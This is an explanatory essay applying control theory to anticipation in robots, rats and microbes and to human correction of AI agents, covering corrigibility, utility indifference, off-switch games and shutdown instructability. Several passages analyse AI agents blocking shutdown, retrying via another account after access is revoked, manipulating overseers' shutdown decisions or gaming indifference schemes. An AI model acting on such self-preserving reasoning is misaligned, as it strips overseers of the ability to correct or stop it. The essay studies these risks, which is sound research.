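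Even when prevention is worthwhile, stopping the person may not be the best precaution. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being shut down, which would lose it 100 units of value. Blocking the shutdown uses 5 units, while writing handover notes uses 1 and lets someone else preserve 90 of the 100. The expected loss is 10 units if the agent does nothing, 5 if it blocks the shutdown, and 2 if it writes the notes. Once it has written them, blocking the shutdown as well would use 5 units to save 1 more. But if the objective counts only work that the agent completes itself, the notes preserve nothing of value to it, and blocking again has the smallest expected loss.

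## How does a system that reacts learn to anticipate?

A system that only reacts can learn to anticipate if it can sense something that regularly comes before its errors. Each error strengthens the link between the earlier signal and a corrective action, until the signal alone triggers the action and the error no longer occurs. Robots and animals learn this way, and natural selection can produce a similar result in microbes that don't learn. But learning from errors can't prepare a system for a disturbance that destroys it.

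### From reflex to early response

A person who touches a hot stove pulls back only after the burn has begun. The skin could have detected the heat radiating from the stove a moment earlier. *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex* (Porr and Wörgötter, 2002) uses this example to introduce a rule that turns a late reflex into an early response.

Their system has two pathways to the same motor. One is the reflex, a feedback loop of fixed strength. The other starts from a sensor that detects the same disturbance sooner, and its strength is adjustable. With a single filter on each pathway, the motor output is

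v = w₀·u₀ + w₁·u₁

where u₀ is the filtered signal from the reflex sensor and u₁ is the filtered signal from the early sensor. The weight w₀ never changes, while w₁ starts at zero. The filters stretch each signal into a pulse that rises and dies away, so a trace of the early signal remains when the reflex begins. The learning rule is

dw₁/dt = μ·u₁·dv/dt

where μ is a small positive learning rate. The early sensor's weight grows if its trace is present while the motor output is rising, and shrinks if the trace is present while the output is falling.

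Suppose μ is 0.1 and the trace is 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at three successive moments. The reflex raises the output from 0 to 1 at the second moment, and the output returns to 0 at the third. The weight gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and then loses 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, for a net gain of 0.025. If the sensor had responded one moment after the reflex began, its trace would have been 1 as the output fell, and the weight would have lost 0.1. The rule therefore gives more weight to signals that come before the reflex.

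After enough repetitions, the early signal produces a response on its own. If that response prevents the collision or the burn, u₀ stays at zero. The early signal still affects the output, but each complete pulse leaves the weight unchanged, because the weight gains as much while the signal rises as it loses while the signal falls. Learning stops because the reflex has stopped, so the system needs no reward signal or separate test of success to end it.

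Porr and Wörgötter proved that if something shifts the weights away from this solution, learning moves them back. The proof assumes a linear system, slow learning and disturbances far enough apart for the system to settle between them. The solution approximates the ideal compensator −G/P that an engineer would calculate from a model, but the system learns it from repeated errors. Since the delay between the two signals is unknown at first, the system uses several filters of different speeds and learns a weight for each.

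The rule was tested on a robot with three collision sensors, two range finders and only two artificial neurons, one for speed and one for steering. A built-in reflex made the robot back away and turn after hitting something. In an arena with three obstacles, the robot collided often at first, but after learning it drove without collisions. The weights kept changing slightly after the last collision because the signals from the two range finders were correlated.

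The robot usually learned to keep driving and steer around the obstacles, but sometimes it learned to stop in front of one or rock back and forth. All of these behaviours avoid collisions, which is all the rule requires. The reflex remained in place, so the robot could still react if the early response failed.

### A learned command or a learned expectation

The robot learns a motor command, but anticipation could also come from learning what to expect. People about to catch a heavy ball tense their muscles just before it lands, so the impact doesn't unbalance them. Researchers call this an anticipatory postural adjustment, but disagree about what the brain has learned.

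In a widely accepted account, the brain learns an inverse model, which converts a warning into the muscle commands needed to offset the disturbance. The model is trained by past errors in movement. *The Perceptual Shaping of Anticipatory Actions*, by Maffei, Herreros and colleagues, proposes a chain of sensory predictions instead. The sight of the ball would lead to a prediction of pressure on the hands, which would lead to a prediction of losing balance. The motor system would then respond to the predicted loss of balance much as it responds to a real one.

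When the two accounts were compared in a simulated postural task, only learning in the sensory system produced anticipation that was robust and carried over to new conditions. One likely reason is that a learned muscle command suits only the body that learned it. If the person puts on a heavy backpack, the old command is wrong, but the ball still pushes as hard as predicted, and the balance system can work out a new correction. The simulation shows that sensory learning works better in that task, but it doesn't show that human brains use it.

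The sensory account also requires adding less to the system. A feedback controller that can already correct an error can act early if it receives a predicted error instead of a measured one. Similarly, an AI agent that can work around obstacles may need only a prediction of the next obstacle to work around it in advance.

### How a late penalty changes an earlier choice

Porr and Wörgötter's rule works only if a trace of the early signal lasts until the reflex. That is a problem when a mistake has consequences an hour later. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988, handles longer gaps by passing information about a loss back through the states that led to it.

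The learner keeps an estimate V of the total future reward from each state. After moving from state *s* to state *s′* and receiving reward *r*, it makes the change

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old estimate and a newer one based on what has just happened. The learning rate α sets how much of this error to correct, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

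Suppose a coding agent passes through three states in training. In state A, it has finished 10 minutes of editing and must choose whether to save. In state B, it is running a large test, and in state C, the server's memory is nearly full. The server crashes after C, and if the agent did not save, it loses the 10 minutes of work, a reward of −10. Saving takes 2 minutes and prevents the loss, so the agent gives it a value of −2.

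With α at 0.5, γ at 1 and every other estimate starting at zero, the estimates for unsaved work develop as follows:

| After crash number | Not saving at A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −5 | −8.75 |
| 4 | −3.13 | −6.88 | −9.38 |

The first crash lowers only the estimate for C. On the second run, the agent moves from B to a state it now expects to be bad, so the estimate for B falls as well. On the third run, the estimate for the choice at A falls too. After the fourth crash, the agent rates not saving as worse than saving, and on the fifth run it saves its work before any sign of trouble appears.

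The agent's estimate for not saving is a single number, −3.13. It doesn't describe a crash, and it would be the same if a colleague had deleted the files instead. The agent can therefore prepare for a disturbance without being able to predict what it will be, much as the enzyme in forward activation speeds up without calculating anything.

Porr and Wörgötter point out that the robot's weights settle when its reflex is no longer triggered, whereas a temporal-difference learner stops changing when its predictions match the rewards it receives. It could keep receiving the penalty while predicting it perfectly. It acts early only if it has an alternative with a higher value.

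### Drug tolerance that depends on a place

Animals can learn to correct a disturbance inside their own bodies before it begins. Heroin slows breathing, and the body responds with changes that counteract the drug. *The Heroin Overdose Mystery* (Siegel, 2016) argues that a person needs this feedback to survive even a first dose. With repeated use, the surroundings where the person takes the drug begin to trigger the same changes in advance. This is Pavlovian conditioning, named for Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at a sound that regularly preceded food. It contributes to tolerance, the declining effect of a repeated dose.

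If tolerance depends partly on surroundings, a familiar dose should be more dangerous in a place not previously associated with the drug. Siegel, Hinson and colleagues (1982) tested this on rats in *Heroin "Overdose" Death*. Rats in two groups each received 15 heroin injections, one every other day, in doses rising from 1 to 8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. On the days between, they received a harmless sugar solution in a different room. Some rats received heroin in the room where they lived and sugar in a room with constant background noise. For the others, the rooms were swapped. A third group received only sugar, in both rooms.

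Every rat then received 15 milligrams of heroin per kilogram, nearly twice the largest earlier dose. A transcription of the article in FromThePage's *Pages That Need Review* gives the results:

| Earlier injections | Place of the final dose | Number of rats | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin and sugar | The usual heroin room | 37 | 32.4 percent |
| Heroin and sugar | The usual sugar room | 42 | 64.3 percent |
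| Sugar only | Either room | 28 | 96.4 percent |

Earlier doses of heroin reduced mortality by 64 percentage points in the usual heroin room but by only 32 in the sugar room, so about half of the protection depended on the place. The two heroin groups had received the same doses at the same intervals and were familiar with both rooms, so neither drug history nor an unfamiliar room explains the difference. In all six repetitions of the experiment, a larger share of the rats died in the sugar room than in the heroin room.

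The rats that died typically died about three minutes after the injection started, which left little time for a response that began only once the drug took effect. Siegel and colleagues didn't measure the early response directly in this experiment, but inferred it partly from other studies, in which a harmless injection given where an animal usually receives a drug often produced the opposite of the drug's effect.

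The evidence from people is consistent with this but weaker. Siegel describes a man in Budapest who died in 1999 after taking about as much heroin as he had taken safely the day before. He normally injected at home with his wife, but that day he was alone in a public toilet. Most overdose survivors interviewed in Newark and Barcelona also said they had taken the drug in unusual settings. These accounts rely on memory, and an unusual setting may come with other changes, such as a different supplier.

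### What repeated errors can teach

The rats in the sugar room show how much this kind of anticipation depends on a reliable cue. Their bodies could counteract heroin, but the room gave the wrong signal. Learned predictions also reflect how unreliable a cue is. If only one unsaved run in ten ended in a crash, a coding agent with a small learning rate would come to predict an average loss of about 1 minute, too little to justify saving.

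The learner also has to survive its errors, often many of them. The coding agent needed four crashes with a learning rate of 0.5, and would need 16 with a rate of 0.1. A higher rate speeds up learning but makes the estimate jump after every unusual result. Once the agent prevents the errors, it can no longer learn from them. If engineers repaired the server, an agent that always saved would never discover that saving had become unnecessary. For this reason, reinforcement learning programs usually make agents try other actions occasionally.

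Even a perfect cue is useless if it comes too late to act on. A robot that needs 40 centimetres to turn can't avoid a wall that its range finder detects at 30. It could learn to drive more slowly, which shortens the distance it needs, but then the useful cue is one that indicates a wall may be near before the range finder detects it.

### Evolution in place of learning

Natural selection can connect a cue to a response without any individual learning the connection. When the gut bacterium *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, its surroundings quickly warm, and oxygen levels drop later as the bacterium moves into the gut. *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (Tagkopoulos, 2008) tested whether warming prepares the bacterium for the loss of oxygen.

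Warming from 25 to 37 degrees made the bacteria reduce the activity of genes for using oxygen, even though oxygen was still plentiful. Across the genome, the response to warming had a correlation of 0.39 with the response to an oxygen drop, compared with −0.06 for ultraviolet light and 0.11 for salt stress. Tagkopoulos then grew bacteria with warming 40 minutes before a *rise* in oxygen. The link weakened in fewer than 100 generations. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. The cell's chemistry therefore doesn't force the two responses to occur together.

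The link also works in reverse, since a fall in oxygen activates genes that protect against heat. The bacteria may have evolved to treat two conditions that usually occur together as one situation, regardless of which comes first. *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) provides clearer evidence of anticipation, because the links it reports follow the order of events.

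In the gut, *E. coli* meets the sugar lactose before it meets maltose. Mitchell found that lactose switched on the maltose genes to a little over a third of their full activity, while maltose had no effect on the lactose genes. Growing on lactose first also helped the bacteria do better on maltose, but growing on galactose or sucrose first did not. In three lines of bacteria that had lived on lactose without maltose for 500 generations, the early response had largely disappeared, though they could still digest maltose. Zimmer (2009), in *Microcosm Week*, notes that the bacteria's genes changed over many generations, which is different from the learning seen in Pavlov's dogs, whose brains changed during their lives.

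Mitchell found a similar pattern in wine yeast. During fermentation, yeast encounters heat and alcohol before oxidative stress (damage from reactive forms of oxygen). Mild heat followed by mild alcohol increased survival under severe oxidative stress 58-fold, whereas salt stress barely helped. Mitchell then tested 29 strains, each lacking a gene that heat switches on. About 65 percent of them were more vulnerable to oxidative stress, and none was significantly more vulnerable to heat. These genes therefore seem to prepare the yeast for the later stress rather than help it survive the heat.

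Such links don't always evolve where they might seem useful. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, compared the bacterium's responses to seven nutrients with the order in which the gut supplies them, and found 67 percent of the expected anticipatory responses. In one exception, galactose comes before maltose but switches the maltose genes off. Mutants with the expected link were 12 to 20 percent less fit, apparently because the burden of making the maltose proteins early outweighed the benefit.

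*Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports weaker evidence of anticipation in another species, *Shewanella oneidensis*. Only two of 203 pairs of growth conditions showed possible anticipation, and in the stronger case the bacterium may simply be unable to tell two foods apart. The search paired laboratory conditions whether or not one follows the other in nature, so it provides little evidence about the sequences in the gut. But it shows that activity in unneeded genes isn't enough to establish anticipation.

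Mitchell also tried to create a new link between maltose and heat in *E. coli* by repeatedly giving the bacteria maltose and then a heat shock. After three months, maltose didn't trigger preparation for heat. The bacteria had become more resistant to heat in general, which protected them from the shock without their having to predict it.

### Disturbances that end the learner

If the coding agent's first crash had been a terminal disturbance that erased its estimates, there would have been no second run in which the loss could pass from C to B. The agent can still be prepared for such an event, but not through its own experience of it.

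Selection is one way a reactive system can come to anticipate. *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future* (López García de Lomana and Baliga, 2017) describes an experiment that repeatedly exposed yeast to caffeine and then to a lethal toxin. In as few as 50 generations, the yeast evolved a response to caffeine that helped it survive the toxin. Cells killed by the toxin did not learn from it, but cells that already happened to respond usefully to caffeine were more likely to leave descendants.

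This can work quickly. Suppose a toxin kills 90 percent of ordinary cells but only half of the cells with a rare mutation that makes caffeine trigger a defence. Each exposure multiplies the ratio of mutants to ordinary cells by five. If the mutants start at one in a million and otherwise grow equally well, they outnumber the rest after nine exposures, so most of the population is then prepared for the toxin, though a great many cells have died in the process.

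Training can do the same for AI agents with less lost. In reinforcement learning, a program usually keeps its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, when an episode ends, so the next episode starts with any changes made in the last one. An agent may therefore enter use with a response to shutdown that it acquired over thousands of shutdowns in training. If its parameters no longer change once it is in use, the agent learns nothing from a shutdown at that stage, although its developers can use the record to train a successor.

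Milder versions of an event can also prepare a learner for a lethal one. The experienced rats had never received more than 8 milligrams of heroin per kilogram before the final dose of 15, which killed nearly all the rats new to the drug. Similarly, an agent that has been paused and restarted several times might apply what it learned to a permanent shutdown. That works only if the milder event resembles the terminal one in the ways that matter, and the agent continues after a pause but not after a permanent shutdown.

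The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a more flexible solution in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He contrasted Skinnerian creatures, which try an action and learn from the result, with Popperian creatures, which first test possible actions in an internal model. The names come from the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that such testing lets our hypotheses die in our place. A Skinnerian creature must survive a fall to learn that a cliff is dangerous, while a Popperian creature can avoid stepping off because its model predicts the fall.

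This works only if the model is general enough to cover an event that the creature has never experienced. Suppose an agent has stopped other programs and seen that their unsaved data disappears. It also represents itself as a program, and it reads that an operator will stop it at five o'clock. It can then predict that its own unsaved work will disappear at five, though nobody has stopped it before. A temporal-difference learner with a separate estimate for each state could not make this prediction, because its estimate for a state it had never visited would still have its starting value.

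A system can also prepare by using what others report, as the operator's message illustrates. People avoid live rails and poisonous mushrooms mostly because someone has told them to. Dennett called creatures Gregorian, after the psychologist Richard Gregory, if they improve their thinking with tools from their culture, above all words. A language model's training text contains reports from others too, including accounts of machines that were switched off.

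Experience is a poor check on an agent's predictions about terminal disturbances, such as a shutdown. The agent can't correct a mistaken expectation that it will keep running, because it has stopped by the time the prediction fails. If it wrongly expects a shutdown, it may take a precaution and then conclude that the precaution is why it is still running.

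## Is a human correction a disturbance or a new instruction?

A control diagram can represent a human correction as a disturbance for the agent to cancel, a new set point for it to follow, or the output of a second controller that controls the agent. Control theory doesn't determine which representation is right, but it shows that the choice matters more as agents improve, because a controller that cancels disturbances well also follows its set point closely.

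### Three places in the diagram

Suppose a person finds a room too warm at 20 degrees and wants it at 17. The thermostat has a loop gain of 9. The person could open a window far enough to cool the air by 3 degrees, but the thermostat responds with more heat, lets through only a tenth of the cooling, and holds the room at 19.7. If the person turns the dial down to 17 instead, the change in temperature is

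change = 9 × (−3 − change), and therefore change = −2.7

and the room falls to 17.3 degrees. In general, with a loop gain of L, a share 1/(1 + L) of a disturbance gets through, and a share L/(1 + L) of a set-point change. The two shares always add up to one. With a gain of 99, the window moves the room by 0.03 degrees and the dial moves it by 2.97.

The person is also a controller, who compares the room's temperature with the one they want and acts on the thermostat. The thermostat and the room together are the system the person controls, and a fault in the thermostat is one of the disturbances. Engineers call it cascade control when an outer controller (here, the person) adjusts the set point of an inner one (the thermostat). The person can also reprogram the thermostat or cut its power, and cutting the power works regardless of what the thermostat has calculated.

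Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, consider whether interventions are more like disturbances or control inputs. They define an intervention as any deliberate change to the process that generates an AI system's data, such as a traffic light that alters how road users move. They acknowledge that interventions resemble disturbances because the AI system usually does not select them. But they liken interventions to control inputs, because a system should be robust against disturbances, whereas an intervention is supposed to have an effect. They class unknown interventions as disturbances.

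That definition covers far more than a person stopping an agent, but the exception matters for agents too. Suppose a coding agent loses access to a folder. Its password may have expired, or a supervisor may have decided that it should leave the folder alone, and the error message could be the same in both cases. It would be reasonable for the agent to look for another way in if the password had expired, but wrong if a supervisor had revoked its access. To tell which happened, the agent needs some evidence of who acted and why.

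Ullrich and colleagues also suggest that designers specify in advance which circumstances should change a system's behaviour, and by how much, and which should not. For example, a self-driving car should respond to a change in the behaviour of a child on the pavement but not to slight sensor noise. Testers could apply the same method to an agent by varying only whether a supervisor has asked it to stop.

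Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, describes what happens when an agent treats a correction as a disturbance. Developers value persistence because an agent that gives up at every setback is useless for a long project. But an agent that also persists against a shutdown order or a change in its instructions treats the person as one more obstacle to overcome. Resistance could therefore arise from the same persistence that makes an agent useful elsewhere. Chin offers this as an interpretation of other researchers' shutdown tests and didn't test it separately. One precaution Chin discusses is a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the agent's agreement, like the power cut in the cascade.

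### Two controllers, one variable

Placing a correction among the disturbances leads to a contest. Suppose one tenant sets a heater to 22 degrees and another sets an air conditioner to 18, in a room that would settle at 20 with both machines off. Each machine supplies 4.5 kilowatts per degree of error, and each kilowatt moves the temperature by 2 degrees. The temperature *y* is then

y = 20 + 9(22 − y) − 9(y − 18), and therefore y = 20

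The room is at the same temperature it would have been without the machines, though each is running at 9 kilowatts. Each machine's output is a disturbance to the other, so the heater responds to the cold air as it would to an open window, and the air conditioner responds to the warm air as it would to a sunny afternoon. Raising both loop gains to 99 increases the power to 99 kilowatts each and leaves the temperature at 20.

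With integral action, both machines keep increasing their output until one reaches its limit, because each has an error of 2 degrees that doesn't shrink. If the heater can supply at most 10 kilowatts and the air conditioner 12, the room settles at 18 degrees, with the air conditioner running at 11 kilowatts. The temperature therefore depends on which machine is more powerful, regardless of which tenant has the better reason.

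A supervisor and a coding agent could get into the same contest. The supervisor deletes a feature, but the agent's task description still includes it, so the agent restores it. The supervisor deletes it again and withdraws the agent's access, and the agent tries a different account. The supervisor could end this by editing the task description, which changes the agent's set point rather than its work.

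*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) treats conflicts between AI systems as games in which each system's state depends on the other's actions and each minimises its own cost. In a Nash equilibrium, neither can lower its cost by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose each of the two machines has a cost equal to the squared distance from its set point plus the square of the power it uses. In equilibrium, each runs at 4 kilowatts, at a cost of 2² + 4² = 20. With both off, each would have a cost of only 4, but this is not an equilibrium, because the heater could cut its cost to 0.8 by turning on alone.

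Perrier proposes changing the objectives, restricting the permitted actions or improving communication between the systems. For the tenants, this means agreeing on a temperature, capping the machines or connecting them to one thermostat. Perrier leaves games between AI agents and their human overseers to future research.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) warns against building such a contest into a single machine. If a toaster burns the bread, the paper argues, its designer shouldn't add a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. Soares and colleagues are objecting to the proposal to penalize an agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking its off switch. An agent that gains from resisting would still have a reason to search for forms of resistance that the penalties don't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search,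 even if its designers expect the search to fail.

### When an agent can foresee a new set point

If a correction is a change of set point, a plain feedback controller follows it once it happens. A controller with a forecast acts sooner. Suppose the set point will drop from 20 degrees to 17 at ten in the evening, and the room can cool by only 0.1 degrees a minute. The squared error, added up minute by minute, totals 90 if cooling starts at ten and 22.5 if it starts at 9:45. A controller that minimizes this total therefore lets the room cool while the dial still reads 20.

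Acting on a prediction is sensible when events follow a fixed timetable, but riskier when an agent predicts what a person will decide. An agent that expects its supervisor to cancel a feature tomorrow might stop working on it today, or delete it. If the supervisor then keeps the feature, the agent has disobeyed a real instruction in favour of one that nobody gave. Preparing in a way the agent can easily undo, such as moving the feature into a separate file, does much less harm if the forecast is wrong.

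Another problem arises when the agent can influence the user's decision. A controller can reduce its error by changing either the measured value or the set point. A thermostat cannot change its own set point, but an agent that talks to its user can try to persuade the user to change it. For example, an agent asked to speed up slow code can argue that the code is already fast enough.

The agent's incentive depends on how it scores future outcomes. If it scores them all by its present goal, a change of goal looks like a loss, because it will then work towards something else. If it scores each outcome by whatever goal applies at the time, it gains by steering people towards giving it goals that are easy to satisfy.

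Soares and colleagues analyse the second method in a three-step model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent receives the value of its ordinary task if they don't press the button, and a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if they do.

Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with a probability of 40 percent. By giving up 1 unit of the task's value, the agent can lower that probability to 10 percent or raise it to 70 percent. Its expected scores are:

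| Reward *c* for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 14 | 10.1 | 16.7 |

In this example, the agent accepts a loss to prevent shutdown if *c* is below 7 and to cause it if *c* is above 11. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist whenever the agent can take actions of this kind. If the reward is too large, the agent might even misbehave deliberately so that someone presses the button. The safe range also shrinks as the loss from manipulation gets smaller. If that loss is only 0.1 units, *c* has to lie between 9.7 and 10.1.

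### Corrigibility and indifference

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite these incentives. Under their definition, the agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it builds.

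One proposed repair adjusts the shutdown reward automatically, so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. For a first action *a*, the adjustment is

f(a) = E[task value | no press, a] − E[shutdown reward | press, a]

where E stands for the expected value. The agent then has no reason to pay even a small cost to change the probability of a press, and if someone presses the button it does shut down. This approach is called utility indifference.

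Utility indifference is flawed because, until someone presses the shutdown button, the agent plans as if nobody ever will. It therefore won't use any resources to make sure that its other software obeys a shutdown order. If it writes a program to run construction machinery, and a version that ignores the order takes slightly fewer resources, it chooses that version.

The other flaw is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed when it is unlucky. Suppose it will receive 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected reward is 5 if it just watches the toss. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. An unpressed button would then always mean heads, so the expected task value given no press would rise to 10, and the adjustment would raise the shutdown reward to match. The agent would receive 10 however the coin landed, so it builds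 the arm even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) examine a later version, causal indifference, that avoids both problems in these examples. The agent scores each plan in two imagined worlds. Something outside its influence forces a shutdown request in one and prevents it in the other. Forcing the request doesn't affect the coin, so the arm is no longer worth building. The agent also has a reason to make its machinery stoppable, since one of the two worlds contains a shutdown. In control terms, it can prepare for a change of set point, but it doesn't count its own influence on that change. It still has no reason to keep the person properly informed, and a badly informed person may never ask for the shutdown.

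### A button press as evidence

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot's true set point is whatever the human prefers, and the robot is unsure what that is. Pressing the switch gives the robot a measurement of the human's preferences without changing them, much as a thermometer reading corrects an estimate of the temperature.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a robot three options: take an action whose value to the human it doesn't know, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows the action's value and always chooses well, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action when it is worth −10. The robot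 therefore gains 4 by letting the human switch it off.

A fallible human reduces this gain. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*q*, so the robot should defer only if *q* is below 40 percent. A robot that is 95 percent sure the action is good should defer only if *q* is below 5 percent. In this example, the robot should defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

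A robot that is certain has no reason to defer to someone who sometimes makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a version in which the human first communicates a preference, from which the robot estimates the human's values. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee this. The paper's practical advice is to avoid machine-learning models that don't account for their own uncertainty.

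The robot can therefore become less deferential as it learns. Each observation of the human makes its estimate more precise, and eventually another press of the switch is worth less to it than getting on with the job. That would be harmless if the estimate were right. But Soares and colleagues point out that a robot can be uncertain about how to pursue its objective without considering that the whole objective might be a mistake. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, while resisting anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them.

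### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a standard based on what the agent does and what follows from it, so that nobody has to inspect the agent's motives. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it could open a new window after the user has asked. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

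- Obedience: if the person requests shutdown, the agent and everything it has built shut down.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what the person knows, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline.

Caution rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable, for example by becoming the only holder of a company's passwords. Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. The person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys, so it continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which caution makes acceptable.

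Under this definition, the agent resembles a control loop in which the vigilant person is a working sensor and the shutdown command is a working actuator. Carey and Everitt contrast this agent with one that works out what the person values and stops when it should, whether or not it follows the request. The second agent can serve the person well until the person comes to value being obeyed. If the agent is obedient and the person is vigilant, the person stays in control after changing their mind, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

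These conditions are hard to meet. Vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the person, and a designer who could write that down would have much less need for corrections. Vigilance must also hold with certainty. Even when the conditions are met, the definition permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while also talking people into giving it more computing power.

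*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The escalator would have stopped if anyone had pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without doing so, and he died ten days later. Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm involving AI, and found no stop in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. The missing element was mostly a technical means of stopping the system in agentic cases, and mostly legal authority in cases of informational and economic harm. The loop therefore needs both a stop button and someone with the evidence and authority to use it.

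### Guides and sensors

Like any other controller, overseers can correct an agent's mistakes or try to prevent them. Birgitta Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) applies the engineering terms to both approaches. Guides are feedforward controls that shape the agent's work before it starts, such as written coding conventions. Sensors are feedback controls that examine the work afterwards, such as tests, automatic style checkers and reviews by another AI model.

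According to Böckeler, an agent with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes, while an agent with only guides follows rules but no one finds out whether they worked. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 30 percent of its tasks. A guide that prevents two-thirds of those mistakes leaves 10 percent, and a sensor that catches four-fifths leaves 6 percent. Using both leaves 2 percent, if the sensor still catches four-fifths of the mistakes that the guide doesn't prevent.

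The person's job is to improve the controls whenever a problem recurs. This resembles the robot that learned from collisions to steer earlier, except that here the person learns the lesson and writes it into a guide. Delay also matters because mistakes are easier to fix when caught early, so Böckeler recommends running fast, lightweight checks before a change enters the shared code and keeping slower ones for later.

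In a follow-up article, *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), Böckeler defines maintainability, one of the variables to control, as how easy and safe it is to change the code over time. Sensors can measure parts of maintainability, such as duplicated code and missing tests. They are much less reliable at detecting that an agent has misunderstood its instructions, and they can't establish that a program is correct if nobody specified what it should do.

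Böckeler also asks whether a sensor that never fires means the work is good or the sensor is poor. Ashby's argument about error-driven regulators implies that this ambiguity is hard to avoid, because good regulation removes the errors that would show the loop is working. One way to find out is to introduce a known error. Software engineers do this with mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to the code and checks whether the tests fail.

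### Specify once or keep correcting

Some alignment researchers apply the same reasoning to an AI system's goals. A developer who tries to specify the right goals once, for every future situation, relies on feedforward alone. Small mistakes may then grow as the system retrains itself or meets unforeseen circumstances.

Suppose a system's deviation from its intended behaviour grows by 10 percent with each round of training. After fifty rounds it is 117 times as large. Halving the original mistake delays this growth by only about seven rounds. But if evaluators measure the deviation after each round and remove half of it, each round multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, and after ten rounds about 1/400 of the original deviation is left. A rough starting point is good enough in that case, provided the system doesn't do serious harm before the first correction.

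Developers can pause training until evaluation results arrive, whereas a room keeps cooling while the thermometer lags. The pause helps only if the system can't act against its overseers in the meantime and will accept the next correction. A system that judges future outcomes by its current goals has a reason to disable the process that updates those goals.

The main objection is that nobody can measure the set point. People disagree about what an AI system should value, and their views change as they learn more. Feedback can't repair a faulty measurement. If the set point is 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, integral action will bring the room to exactly 18, and a higher gain will only get it there faster. Similarly, if human raters favour confident answers over accurate ones, training that follows their ratings closely will produce confident answers.

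Critics add that a developer who could measure misalignment reliably could remove it with ordinary training and wouldn't need control theory. The critics are largely right that developers lack such a measurement. However, training on a measured error is itself a feedback loop, and it can still overcorrect or respond too late.

Perrier argues that formal control theory should nevertheless be central to alignment, and illustrates this with a model of two connected layers. One controller adjusts a network's parameters during training, and another makes small corrections to the network's output in use. The model assumes a single numerical score for behaviour, a known relation between that score and the parameters, and a known target, all of which critics say are missing.

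Perrier replies that gaming a flawed measure is a danger for any method of optimisation, and that robust control can allow for uncertainty and adversaries. This is useful when a designer can bound how far the score may depart from what people want. Without such a bound, we can infer little about the behaviour that matters from a guarantee about the score.

People also disagree about who should close the loop. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes restricting AI systems that can change their own behaviour in response to results without a person in the loop. An open-loop system can't improve itself, so a person has to improve it and can apply judgement in doing so. The essay concedes that two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when someone connects them, and that a language model with fixed parameters can still adapt through its memory. One reader replied that factories have used closed-loop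 controllers with neural networks since the 1990s, with limits on how far and how fast each controller may change its settings.

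## When do reinforcement learners act to avoid human intervention?

A reinforcement learner learns to avoid intervention if being stopped reduces its reward and its learning rule attributes that loss to the choices that led to the stop. Only some common learning rules do this, even when the robot, task and supervisor are the same. An agent that plans with a model of its supervisor can also avoid intervention, even if nobody has ever stopped it.

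### A robot in a corridor

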